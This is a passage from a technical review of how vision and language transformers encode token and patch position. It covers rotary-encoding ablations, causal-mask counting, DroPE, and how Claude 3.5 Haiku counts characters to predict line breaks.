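| reg1-gap | 83.9% → 74.4% | 31.6% → 13.5% | 0.69 → 0.40 | 0.43 → 0.46 |
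| DINOv3 | No classification layer | 31.9% → 5.5% | 0.95 → 0.19 | 0.85 → 0.54 |

The row and column probes are still right 72 to 91% of the time at the edge, while accuracy in the middle falls further. Mannes and colleagues conclude that the edge anchors absolute position and the extra tokens add to it. The edge can clearly anchor position without those tokens. But the exact-position probe loses more than half of its accuracy in every model, and DINOv3, which has four registers and a class token, loses four fifths of its SSDC at block 4. The extra tokens therefore seem to do more than supplement the edge, particularly in DINOv3.

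Blocking these tokens may also cause damage unrelated to position. Heads often put surplus attention on such tokens, and blocking them spreads that attention over the patches instead. The measured losses are therefore an upper estimate of how much positional information the tokens supply.

By block 11, SSDC is back near its normal level in the three models with a single extra token. DINOv3 recovers only partly.

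### Position returns with the rotations

Later blocks did not restore position in the models with learned tables, but they could in models with rotary encoding, which acts in every block. To test how much they restore, Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in blocks 0 to 5, kept them on from block 6, and measured SSDC as the hidden states entered block 11. The four models regained 50 to 71% of their normal spatial structure.

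The fullest tests of different block ranges were on two models. The values below are SSDC, normalised so that 0 is the level with all rotations off and 1 is the level in the intact model.

| Rotations off in blocks | naver, base | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 6 to 11 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 4 to 11 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

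The naver model, trained on ImageNet labels, depends more on rotations in its later blocks. Removing them from the first three blocks loses no structure, but keeping them in only the first four leaves almost none at the end. DINOv3 builds its structure early and keeps it, so rotations in the first four blocks alone preserve 64% of it. Because the measurement comes before block 11 runs, only five of the blocks in "6 to 11" can affect it, compared with six in "0 to 5". The naver model still loses more structure when rotations are removed from the five late blocks than from the six early ones.

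Copying only the attention output of block 5 from one run of the naver model to another restores 45% of the structure lost at that point, whereas copying a single feed-forward layer restored most of it in the supervised model with a learned table. Removing attention from any one of blocks 2, 3 or 4 of the naver model lowers SSDC at block 4 by less than 0.09. These results also indicate that several attention layers contribute to the structure in the naver model.

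Recovery is weaker for single coordinates. When Mannes and colleagues switched off only one axis in blocks 0 to 5, the probe for that axis regained 21 to 47% of its normal advantage over chance by block 11. In all four models, rows recovered at least slightly better than columns.

Mannes and colleagues call this "rebuilding", though the later blocks may just be doing what they always do, not compensating for a loss. In the base naver model, the heads that matter most for recovery are largely those that matter most for SSDC at block 11 in the undamaged model, with a rank correlation of 0.88, which suggests that they are doing their usual work. In DINOv3 the correlation is only 0.27, and the head that contributes most to recovery is normally the least important, so some of the model's recovery may come from heads that otherwise do little for position.

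### The heads that restore each axis

To find these heads, Mannes and colleagues turned the rotations off in blocks 0 to 5 and restored them in the later blocks in all heads but one. They ranked the heads by how much SSDC at block 11 fell when each head's rotations stayed off. They then repeated the test with only the row planes or only the column planes off in the early blocks, to see which coordinate each top head restores.

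Most of these heads favour one axis. Without head 6, the base naver model's row probe recovers 5.2 points less and its column probe 0.1 points less. Without head 2, DINOv3's column probe recovers 9.3 points less and its row probe 0.9 points less. Reg1-gap has one strong head for each axis. But another DINOv3 head restores both axes about equally, and the top head of the small naver model has no effect on either probe beyond the noise of 1.2 points. In the base naver model, none of the four heads tested accounts for much of the column recovery, so that must come from other heads or from many heads together.

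They also measured the effect on classification in the three rotary models that have a classification layer. The third column gives accuracy with rotations off in blocks 0 to 5, and the next two columns give the further loss of accuracy from one head.

| Model | Intact | Blocks 0 to 5 off | Further loss, top head | Further loss, next costliest head | Top head off in the intact model | All rotations off |
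|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naver, base | 84.6% | 70.5% | 4.3 points | 3.4 points | 0.5 points | 38.8% |
| naver, small | 81.3% | 48.7% | 7.6 points | 6.5 points | 1.2 points | 24.0% |
| reg1-gap | 83.9% | 56.3% | 5.7 points | 4.9 points | 0.4 points | 29.5% |

In each model, removing the head that contributes most to the recovery of SSDC also reduces accuracy more than removing any other head. Mannes and colleagues had chosen the head beforehand. Two of the models have twelve heads and the third has six, so the chance of randomly picking the head that most affects accuracy in all three is 1 in 864 (12 × 12 × 6). An earlier run on different images gave similar drops in accuracy for the same heads.

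However, the top head leads the next by only about one point, and only in the damaged model. In the intact models, removing the top head's rotations lowers accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points, and removing those of other heads lowers it more. Some heads even reduce the damaged model's accuracy, which rises by 1.7 points in the base naver model when head 10 also loses its rotations.

The unusual lack of rotation is probably not the main cause of these losses. When Mannes and colleagues gave the top head the angles of shuffled positions, which are familiar values in the wrong places, the resulting loss was 3.5 to 6.2 points, about the same as from removing its rotations. This evidence is imperfect because shuffled angles also create attention patterns that don't occur in training.

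The biggest caveat is that "head" here means one head number across blocks 6 to 11, for example head 6 in each of those six blocks. These six heads have separate weights, and nothing in the architecture links them apart from the number. One of them might restore position alone, or different ones might handle rows and columns. Masking one head in one block at a time would settle this. It is also unknown how these heads restore position. In blocks 6 to 11, they attend to nearer patches than the heads that matter most for early spatial structure, but Mannes and colleagues say this doesn't explain what the position-restoring heads compute.

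### The same recipe with two encodings

Most of the rotary models differ from the models with learned tables in both training and encoding. The exceptions are DeiT-III and the base naver model, which share a training recipe but have different depth profiles.

With its table set to zero, DeiT-III has an SSDC of at most 0.011 at every block, so it never recovers any structure. This makes the training recipe an unlikely explanation for recovery in the naver model. The two tests are not quite equivalent, though, because zeroing the table permanently removes DeiT-III's only source of position, whereas the naver model's rotations resume at block 6. The difference in recovery follows almost directly from how often each encoding acts.

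Both models need their position signal to classify images accurately. DeiT-III's accuracy falls from 84.6% to 23.5% when its position table is zeroed and to 32.1% when the table's rows are permuted, even though a probe can still identify 99.7% of the patches after the permutation. The naver model's accuracy falls to 38.8% with all rotations off and to about 34% with shuffled rotations. These figures don't show that one model relies on position more than the other, because the edits disturb the networks in different ways.

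### A model with both encodings

The hybrid model has a learned table and rotations, so Mannes and colleagues could remove either one from the same trained network. These are its SSDC values:

| Condition | Block 8 | Block 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Rotations off | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Table removed | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Without rotations, the hybrid keeps at least 96% of its normal SSDC through block 6 and then loses most of it. Without the table, SSDC stays near zero until block 3 and then climbs almost to its normal level. The table therefore provides the early structure and the rotations provide the late structure, just as in models with only one encoding. Both results come from the same network, so differences in training can't explain them.

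At block 4, a probe for a patch's exact position is right 85.1% of the time in the intact hybrid, 88.6% with the rotations off, and 4.1% with the table removed. The hidden states still contain each patch's position when the rotations are off, but classification accuracy falls from 80.5% to 37.4%.

The likely reason is that rotations both put position into the hidden states and determine which patches a head attends to. A head that has learned to use rotations to find the patch to the left of the current one can't do so when they are off, even if every hidden state still contains its patch's row and column. To use those coordinates instead, the head would need query and key matrices that compare them, which were unnecessary during training. A probe on the hidden states doesn't test this use of position.

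Mannes and colleagues don't report the hybrid's accuracy with only the table removed, so it isn't known whether the model could classify images well on rotations alone.

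## Locating position in language models with rotary encoding or none

A rotary vision transformer can use the image's edges and its class token as reference points for absolute position. A language model has a simpler reference point, the start of the text, because the causal mask gives every token a different number of tokens to attend to. The mask does this with or without rotary encoding, so its effect is easiest to study in models with no position encoding.

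### Counting with a causal mask

Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token it can attend to. The first token carries a marker with the value 1, and all the others carry 0. The token at position t attends to t tokens, including itself, so each of them gets a weight of 1/t, and the head's output is

(1/t) · 1 + (1/t) · 0 + … + (1/t) · 0 = 1/t.

The output differs at every position, so a single layer is enough to put position into the hidden states. The start-of-text token that many language models use can act as the marker.

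The signal fades quickly, because the outputs at neighbouring positions differ by only 1/t − 1/(t + 1) = 1/(t(t + 1)).

| Position t | Output | Difference from the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Many models run in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits, so around position 1,000, about eight neighbouring positions round to the same value of 1/t.

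Unmasked attention can't do this. In a text of T tokens, every token attends to all T of them, so the output is 1/T at every position.

The masked version also fails if nothing distinguishes the first token. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model without positional encoding gives the same output at every position of a text that repeats a single token. As with identical image patches, rotary encoding doesn't remove this limit.

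In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues turned the counting idea into a general proof. As Gelberg and colleagues summarise it, the first attention layer of a decoder (a model with a causal mask) can reconstruct every position perfectly without any position encoding, and later layers can imitate absolute or relative encodings. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, see a practical limitation in the proof's use of the universal approximation theorem. The theorem guarantees that some feed-forward network can approximate a function such as the map from 1/t to t, but not that the network is small or that training will find it.

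### Position in an untrained model

Variation among tokens can also reveal position, without the marker that the counting argument needs. The average of t independent random numbers, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of 1/t. A head that attends evenly computes such an average, so the variance of its output shrinks as the text goes on.

In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) calculated how the variance of the attention output depends on position in a model with random weights. At position t, the variance is about d²σ⁴/t, where d is the width of the hidden state and σ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. With their values of d = 768 and σ = 0.02, that is 0.094/t. Attention is close to even in such a model because random weights produce attention scores that barely differ.

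Layer normalisation rescales every hidden state but preserves the proportions of the mixture, so a later layer can still distinguish early tokens from late ones. A token's own embedding has a variance of 0.0004, so it accounts for about 0.4% of the hidden state's variance at position 1, 30% at position 100 and 68% at position 512.

To check this, Chi and colleagues fed random vectors to a model with frozen random weights and trained a small two-layer probe on its hidden states. The probe recovered position, and did better on deeper models. They then trained a model on real text. Its lowest layer still followed the predicted curve closely, but the higher layers departed from it.

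Running averages give a second clue to position, because they are more similar at nearby positions than at distant ones. If all the token vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the averages at positions s and t, with s before t, have a cosine similarity of √(s/t). That is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, but 0.1 for positions 10 and 1,000. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the position signal in these models to the similarity of nearby embeddings. This clue also weakens later in the sequence, because neighboring averages become almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9995 for positions 1,000 and 1,001.

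The fact that position can be read from a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to encode it during training. An untrained copy of the same network is a better baseline than chance.

### Trained models without encoding

The main experiments on trained models date from 2022 and 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) reports on models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on English texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 13.10 without positional encoding, 13.05 with a learned table, 12.93 with fixed sinusoids and 12.51 with ALiBi.

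They also trained a two-layer probe on each layer to predict a token's exact position. In the model without encoding, the probe is no better than chance at first but can predict position within four layers. By the middle of the network, its average error is about the same as in the model with a learned table. The predictions are accurate near the beginning of the text and become less precise later, as expected from a signal that shrinks like 1/t. All the models lose much of their position information in the final layers.

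To test whether the model uses this information, Haviv and colleagues picked a random token and shuffled all the tokens before it. The average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The model is therefore sensitive to word order, but shuffling also breaks up phrases. The loss could rise just as much if the model tracked only which words are adjacent and never used the absolute position that the probe reads.

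Their evidence for the role of the causal mask is stronger. They trained a RoBERTa-style model, which has no causal mask, to fill in hidden words. Its perplexity was 147.18 without position encoding and 4.06 with a learned position table.

The 1/t signal may also explain why the small OPT-style model that Voita and colleagues trained without encoding had positional neurons but no oscillatory ones. Because 1/t falls steadily, a neuron can use a single cut-off to mark a range of positions. For example, ReLU(0.01 − 1/t) is zero up to position 100 and positive after that. An oscillatory neuron would need an input that rises and falls repeatedly, which a position table can supply but an even average can't. Consistent with this, Voita and colleagues found that the model without encoding relied on broader patterns, such as whether a token lies before or after some point. But longer training might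 have produced oscillatory neurons, since they appear late in training even with a position table.

### Attending to the previous token

A rough count of the preceding tokens doesn't help a model much in finding the previous token. Barbero and colleagues prove that a single attention head without positional encoding can't reliably attend to the previous token or the current one, whatever its weights.

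The proof uses repeated tokens. In "the cat and the dog", the token before "dog" is the second "the". In the first layer, both copies of "the" have the same key, so "dog" must give them equal weight, and neither can receive more than half of its attention. In later layers, the two copies can have different hidden states because the mask lets them attend to different tokens. A model with several layers can therefore get around this limit in ordinary text, but only after earlier layers have made the copies' hidden states different.

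Gelberg and colleagues argue that this makes learning slow. At the start of training, the token embeddings are all small and therefore close together. Averaging keeps them close, so attention stays nearly even in every layer and the training signal for a positional head is weak. The researchers measured this signal in untrained models for heads that attend to the current token and heads that attend to the previous token. The signal was weaker without encoding than with rotary encoding in every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

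In their own training runs, with models of half a billion parameters, the version without encoding had a visibly higher loss than the rotary version throughout. Haviv and colleagues found that a model without encoding did only slightly worse, but they compared it mostly with models using learned tables and sinusoids. It did clearly worse than their model with ALiBi, which, like rotary encoding, gives every head the distances between tokens from the start.

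### Fast and slow rotations in Gemma

Rotary encoding makes a previous-token head easy to build. Let every key be (1, 0) in some rotation plane, and turn every query so that it lines up with the key one position earlier. If the plane turns by ω radians per token, the score for a token r positions back is

cos(ω(r − 1)).

In a plane that turns by 1 radian per token, the previous token scores 1, the current token and the one two back score 0.54, and the one three back scores −0.42. In a plane that turns by 0.0001 radians per token, all four scores agree to seven decimal places. So only fast planes can single out the previous token. In the first plane, the token seven back scores 0.96, but fast planes with other speeds don't share this false peak. Scaling up the queries and keys then makes the attention as sharp as desired.

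Slow planes suit content because they let a head find a relevant word almost regardless of how far back it is. After 1,000 tokens, the slower plane has turned by only 0.1 radians, so a matching query and key still score 0.995.

Barbero and colleagues found this division between fast and slow planes in Google's open model Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 planes each. They measured the average length of the queries and keys in each plane, which limits how much the plane can affect attention. In most layers, the slow planes have by far the longest queries and keys. The fast planes have notably long ones mainly in the first and last layers. Two heads in the first layer use the fast planes heavily. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever the words are. The value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, show no such pattern across planes. Llama 3.1 8B gives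 similar results.

Some heads combine both uses. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text token. It has high activity in the fast planes, which can pick out the previous position, and in a band of slow planes, which Barbero and colleagues believe keep its attention on the start of the text.

These measurements cover ten short Shakespeare quotations, and a long query or key shows only that a plane could matter. Gelberg and colleagues provide a more direct test with YaRN, a method for running rotary models on longer texts that slows the slow planes further and leaves the fast ones nearly unchanged. In a small Qwen2.5 model, YaRN hardly altered the average attention of a positional head but shifted the attention of a content head during a search for a distant fact. They show only one head of each kind, so the result supports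 the division without establishing how general it is.

Barbero and colleagues also trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch with different planes switched off. The table gives each version's perplexity on held-out text from Wikipedia and from Flan, a collection of instructions and answers.

| Planes that rotate | Wikipedia | Flan |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
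| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Rotating only the fastest quarter of the planes provides 83% of the benefit of full rotation on Wikipedia and 66% on Flan. Switching off rotation in the slowest quarter does no harm and may even help, which fits the idea that those planes mainly carry content. But the differences between the top three rows are small and could partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

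The third row also shows a limit of such tests. A model trained without the fastest quarter of its planes does almost as well as one with all of them, even though Gemma 7B builds its positional heads from those planes. The retrained model can use the next fastest planes, which turn by up to 0.1 radians per token, so retraining doesn't show which planes a finished model depends on.

### How position spreads from the first tokens

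Rotations and the mask act inside attention, but they also leave traces in the hidden states. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) isolated these traces in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* by averaging the hidden states at each position over 32,000 texts, much as Song and Zhong had done. They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens in several versions, including one with rotary encoding and one with none.

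After the first layer, only about the first four tokens have distinctive position vectors, and the vectors at all later positions look alike. By the seventh layer, the vectors differ across the whole text. To test whether the later tokens' vectors depend on the earliest tokens, Dong and colleagues removed parts of what certain tokens contribute to attention. The cosine similarities below compare the position vectors beyond token 256 before and after the removal.

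| Part removed | Similarity, no encoding | Perplexity, no encoding | Similarity, rotary | Perplexity, rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 7.56 | 1 | 6.06 |
| Position vectors of tokens 1 to 4 | −0.18 | Over 1,000 | 0.85 | 12.28 |
| Position vectors of tokens 4 to 256 | 0.91 | 13.36 | 0.99 | 6.24 |
| Content of tokens 1 to 4 | 1.00 | 8.20 | 1.00 | 6.63 |

The first four tokens matter far more than the next 250, especially in models without positional encoding. Dong and colleagues call the first four anchors for the positions that follow.

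Another edit does much more damage to the rotary model. A position vector is an average over all positions plus a part specific to one position. When Dong and colleagues removed only the specific part from the first four tokens, the similarity fell to 0.17 and the perplexity rose above 1,000. This edit makes the first tokens resemble average ones, whereas removing the whole vector leaves them unusual. Perhaps later tokens only need the start of the text to differ from the rest, like the marker in the counting example.

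Interventions on the first token call for caution. It is also the usual attention sink, so changing it can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to position. And if every text starts with the same marker, averaging across texts treats everything about that marker as position, leaving no "content" to remove.

Versions with window attention avoid both problems. In one version, which has no position encoding, each token can attend only to the most recent 512 tokens. Again, only the first few tokens have distinctive position vectors after the first layer, and about 512 more tokens gain them with each further layer. Information can travel at most one window per layer, so one would expect this pattern if position information spreads from the start of the text.

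The position vectors also affect attention. Attention usually declines with distance, but removing the vectors' position-specific part from queries and keys eliminates this decline in the version without encoding. It also flattens the decline in the rotary version, even though the rotations remain. A rotary decoder therefore seems to use both the offsets from the rotations and a rough absolute position in its hidden states. Ruscio and colleagues likewise found that attention in Llama 3 responds to absolute position.

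### Rotary encoding without a mask

Text encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so in a rotary encoder the main source of absolute position is missing. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, compared small encoders that differ in their position signal. Each has six layers and learned to fill in hidden words in about 22 billion tokens of English web text. A linear regression then predicted each token's position in texts of 512 tokens. These are its R² values:

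| Layer | Learned table | Relative bias | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

An R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 tokens, and an R² of 0.32 to about 122. Always guessing the middle of the text gives an error of 148. So a linear probe can read little absolute position from the rotary encoder, even at its best layer.

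The paper's text gives an R² of 0.34 for the last layer of the model with a learned position table, but its table of results gives 0.24. The lower figure is more plausible because a related probe, which predicts how many sentences or paragraphs came before a token, scores about the same as this one at every layer, with 0.23 at the last. Either way, most of the position information disappears in the last layer.

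Rotary vision transformers also lack a mask, yet probes recover a patch's row and column from them fairly well. One likely reason is that the signal from the edges has a shorter distance to travel. On a 14 by 14 grid, every patch lies within seven steps of an edge, while the middle of a 512-token text is more than 250 steps from either end. The vision models also have twice as many layers to pass the signal inwards.

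The rotary encoder does represent a more local kind of position, which is how far a token is through its own sentence or line. A probe for this reaches an R² of 0.73, compared with 0.80 in the model with a learned table. To find out where the information comes from, Lequeu and colleagues built an encoder with separate parts for position (48 dimensions, starting from a learned table) and content (720 dimensions). All the information about progress through a sentence was in the content part. It presumably comes from grammar and punctuation, so any encoder that can process a sentence would have access to it.

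The same design helps explain why position fades in the last layer. Lequeu and colleagues' model normally predicts hidden words from the content part alone, and absolute position stays readable. When they trained a copy that predicts words from both parts, position became much harder to read in the last layer, though earlier layers hardly changed. The word-prediction task therefore causes at least some of the loss. Something similar may happen in GPT-2 and in the models that Haviv and colleagues studied, which also lose position near the output, but nobody has run this test on decoders.

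Lacking absolute position doesn't seem to hurt the rotary encoder on standard tasks. It and the model with a learned table both average 0.79 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The rotary encoder is slightly better at finding answers in a passage, with an F1 of 0.86 compared with 0.82. These are small models tested on short texts, and a linear probe can miss position that a model encodes nonlinearly.

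### Removing the encoding after training

If a causal mask can supply position but relying on it alone slows learning, one could train a model with rotary encoding and then remove the encoding. Gelberg and colleagues call this DroPE. They trained a rotary model of half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens, switched off all the rotations, and continued training for another 2 billion tokens at the same text length. Its final perplexity was about the same as that of a model that kept its rotations for all 16 billion tokens, and lower than that of a model that never had them. Removing the rotations earlier gave worse results.

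The method also works on models that have already been trained. SmolLM, with 360 million parameters, regained over 95% of its performance on standard tests after fewer than 5 billion tokens of further training, compared with 600 billion in its original training. Gelberg and colleagues also converted Llama 2 7B, using 20 billion tokens.

The purpose is to handle texts longer than those in training, where rotary models encounter rotation angles they did not see in training. The next table gives the half-billion-parameter models' success rates, in percent, at finding facts hidden in texts twice the training length. The models must find one fact in the first task, the facts under several labels in the second, and all the facts under one label in the third.

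| Model | One fact | Several labels | All under one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotary with YaRN | 0.5 | 17.8 | 14.6 |
| No encoding from the start | 36.2 | 9.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 41.6 | 28.0 | 23.3 |

Recalibration changes the weights, so it shows that a rotary model can learn fairly quickly to get position from the mask. It doesn't show how much position information the model already got that way, so it would be wrong to conclude that rotary models don't need their rotations. Applying the same probe before the rotations are removed, immediately afterward and at the end of recalibration would distinguish what the model already got from the mask from what it learned to get during recalibration.

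The results from Dong and colleagues suggest one reason why the switch is quick: a rotary decoder's hidden states already contain position vectors that spread from the first tokens. But their experiments also cast doubt on the gains for long texts. They removed the encoding from TinyLlama, a rotary model, and trained it on 50 billion more tokens, which is much the same procedure as DroPE. The model's predictions got much worse beyond the training length of 2,048 tokens, and its position vectors moved away from those it had within that length. The training recipes differ, however, and Dong and colleagues measured perplexity, while DroPE was tested mainly on retrieval and question answering. It is unclear how far a position signal from the mask extends until someone runs both measures on the same model.

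It is also uncertain how well DroPE works in very large models, because the published comparisons stop at 7 billion parameters. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a training recipe for a model with 120 billion parameters, schedules a DroPE step before the final low-learning-rate phase, but this is a design choice and doesn't show how well DroPE works at that size.

Many current models omit the encoding only from the layers that attend to the whole text. Those layers can get position from the mask and from what lower layers have written into the hidden states. The lower layers often have rotations and a short attention window, so they can mark local order precisely, which the mask alone does poorly. Switching off the rotations in such a model would therefore also change the position signal in the layers without rotations. To tell the two sources apart, an investigator could leave the rotations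 on and remove the position vectors from the hidden states just before a layer without encoding.

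## Positions a language model has to count for itself

Position encodings number the tokens, but some tasks depend on a location that no encoding supplies, such as how many characters into a line a token is. Tokens differ in length, so the seventh token of a line might end at character 20 or at character 50. The model also receives each token as a single number, without its spelling. It therefore has to compute the character position from the content.

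This matters for text with a fixed line width, such as source code, email archives and court rulings, where a model must predict when a line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction.

### One line with real counts

The main example has a limit of 50 characters per line. Its last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long, and the next word should be "aluminum". In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin".

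| | "tin" | "aluminum" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters so far | 42 | 42 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
| Next word, with its space | 4 | 9 |
| Length of the line with that word | 46 | 51 |
| Correct prediction | The word | A line break |

The text doesn't state the limit. The two earlier lines have 49 and 47 characters. The next word would have brought the first line to 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52, and "aluminum" would fit if it were 51 or 52. The model still gives a line break a probability of 0.79. It may use the length of earlier lines as an estimate of the limit, which gives the right answer for both words here.

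### Features for the character count

Gurnee and colleagues began with a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE, but learns one dictionary of features for several layers together. They traced which features influenced the prediction of the line break after "called", and found two that seemed to depend on the character count. One fires when the count is between about 35 and 55, and the other when it is between about 45 and 65.

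To find the rest, they removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged each feature's activation at each character count, much as other researchers have averaged activations by token position. For ten features, the average varied smoothly and strongly with the count. The ranges of counts where these features are active overlap, so about two are active for most counts, and the ranges widen as the count rises.

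A few overlapping features can mark many counts because their activations are graded. If one feature fades linearly from 1 to 0 between counts 45 and 55 while the next rises from 0 to 1, their activations are 0.7 and 0.3 at count 48, and 0.6 and 0.4 at count 49.

Averaging the layer 2 hidden states at each count gives 150 vectors. Six principal components explain 95% of their variance, and the vectors trace a helix-like curve in the first three. The ten features alone reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

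### Why a curve separates counts better than a line

A linear regression can predict the character count with an R² of 0.985, but storing the count along a single direction would leave little space between neighboring values. The table compares three ways to place 150 counts using vectors no longer than 1. The last arrangement uses two pairs of coordinates, each with a radius of 0.71, so that the full vector has length 1.

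| Arrangement | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 0.013 |
| Half circle | 0.021 |
| One pair makes half a turn, the other makes five turns | 0.150 |

If noise typically shifts a vector by 0.05 along the path, it blurs the count by almost four on the straight line but by only a third of a count on the last curve. The fast pair separates nearby counts. It returns to the same place about every 30 counts, but the slow pair keeps the counts that share a place 0.44 apart.

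Longer vectors would also spread out the line, but layer normalisation would undo much of that effect. This is also one proposed reason for the GPT-2 helix. On a curve, some distant counts become similar again, which also produces stripes in the similarity map. Gurnee and colleagues show that such ripples in similarity appear whenever one packs many vectors into a few dimensions while keeping only neighbours similar.

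The real curve is less precise than the ideal one. A probe with one class per count is typically off by about 5 characters after layer 1, so it can't reliably separate neighbouring counts. The representation becomes more precise over the next two layers.

### Building the count from token lengths

Each token's embedding reflects how many characters the token has. Attention heads in the first two layers add up these lengths, starting from the last line break.

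Gurnee and colleagues explain the principle with a simplified head. By default, it puts all its attention on the last line break, whose value is zero. Each token after the break takes a fixed share of the attention, say 0.05, and has a value proportional to its length. If every word in the example is one token with its preceding space, the lengths are 7, 5, 7, 7, 4, 5 and 7. The output is 0.05 × 42 = 2.1, which is proportional to the character count. But this head would run out of attention after 20 tokens, and it could produce only a straight line.

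Haiku uses several heads to count characters. One head in the first layer attends to the line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. While it attends to the break, its output indicates a count of about 5 to 20 characters. After that, its default estimate is about 40, roughly eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

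Other heads switch at different distances. The output of each first-layer head lies along an almost straight line, but the sum of these outputs is a curve. The five most important of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores each line's length at the line break that ends it, using another family of features with overlapping ranges. Certain attention heads measure how full the current line is by comparing the current token's count, as a query, with the length stored at an earlier line break, as a key.

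Before an attention head compares them, the directions for a count and a width are most alike when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine is only about 0.25. The head's query and key matrices turn the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

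The main computational advantage of a curve is that one head works for many widths. A rotation that lines up count 42 with width 50 can also line up count 72 with width 80. If count and width were single numbers, attention could only multiply them. Count 45 would score twice as high with a width of 100 as with a width of 50, although the line of width 50 is much closer to full.

The evidence here is stronger than for the similar rotation once proposed for GPT-2's previous-token heads, because the alignment is visible in the weights of the heads that detect the end of the line.

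One attention head can't precisely measure the space left on a line. Of the three heads Gurnee and colleagues examined, the first gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters are left. The other two respond most strongly to changes in other ranges, so the sum of all three outputs distinguishes the two cases.

Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the predicted next token in almost perpendicular sets of directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. In the example, 8 characters remain, so " tin", which has 4 characters including the space, falls on one side of the boundary and " aluminum", which has 9, falls on the other. On real text, such a boundary identifies line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors occur because the model predicts a different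 next word from the one in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines or how it handles words that span several tokens.

### What the interventions establish

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues set its main directions to zero in one early layer. This greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

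They also changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" line. To set each new count, they subtracted the average hidden state for 42 characters and added the average for the new count in three early layers. Editing only the six main dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. This is better evidence than zeroing because it replaces one typical value with another, but they report it for only one text. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

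These edits don't show whether the model counts characters or tokens, because both counts rise together along a line. The counting heads adjust their output for the length of each token, which is evidence that the model counts characters.

A further test used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly associated with code, and many of them also changed the heads' attention.

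### The comparison with place cells

Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Gurnee and colleagues liken the ten count features to place cells in an animal on a straight track. They liken the features for characters remaining to boundary cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular distance from a wall. They add that the analogies are "not perfect".

The resemblance lies in the code, since both use many units with limited, overlapping ranges to represent one continuous quantity. The widening ranges also have a parallel, but in how brains represent numbers, where cells tuned to larger numbers respond over wider ranges.

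The comparison with place cells is much weaker when applied to individual parts. A place cell exists whether or not anyone records from it, whereas a count feature is a direction picked out by a separately trained dictionary. The boundary heads act on the whole curve and don't need it divided into ten pieces. A dictionary that allows only a few active features per token also tends to divide a smooth curve into local ranges, so the place-cell pattern could come partly from the method.

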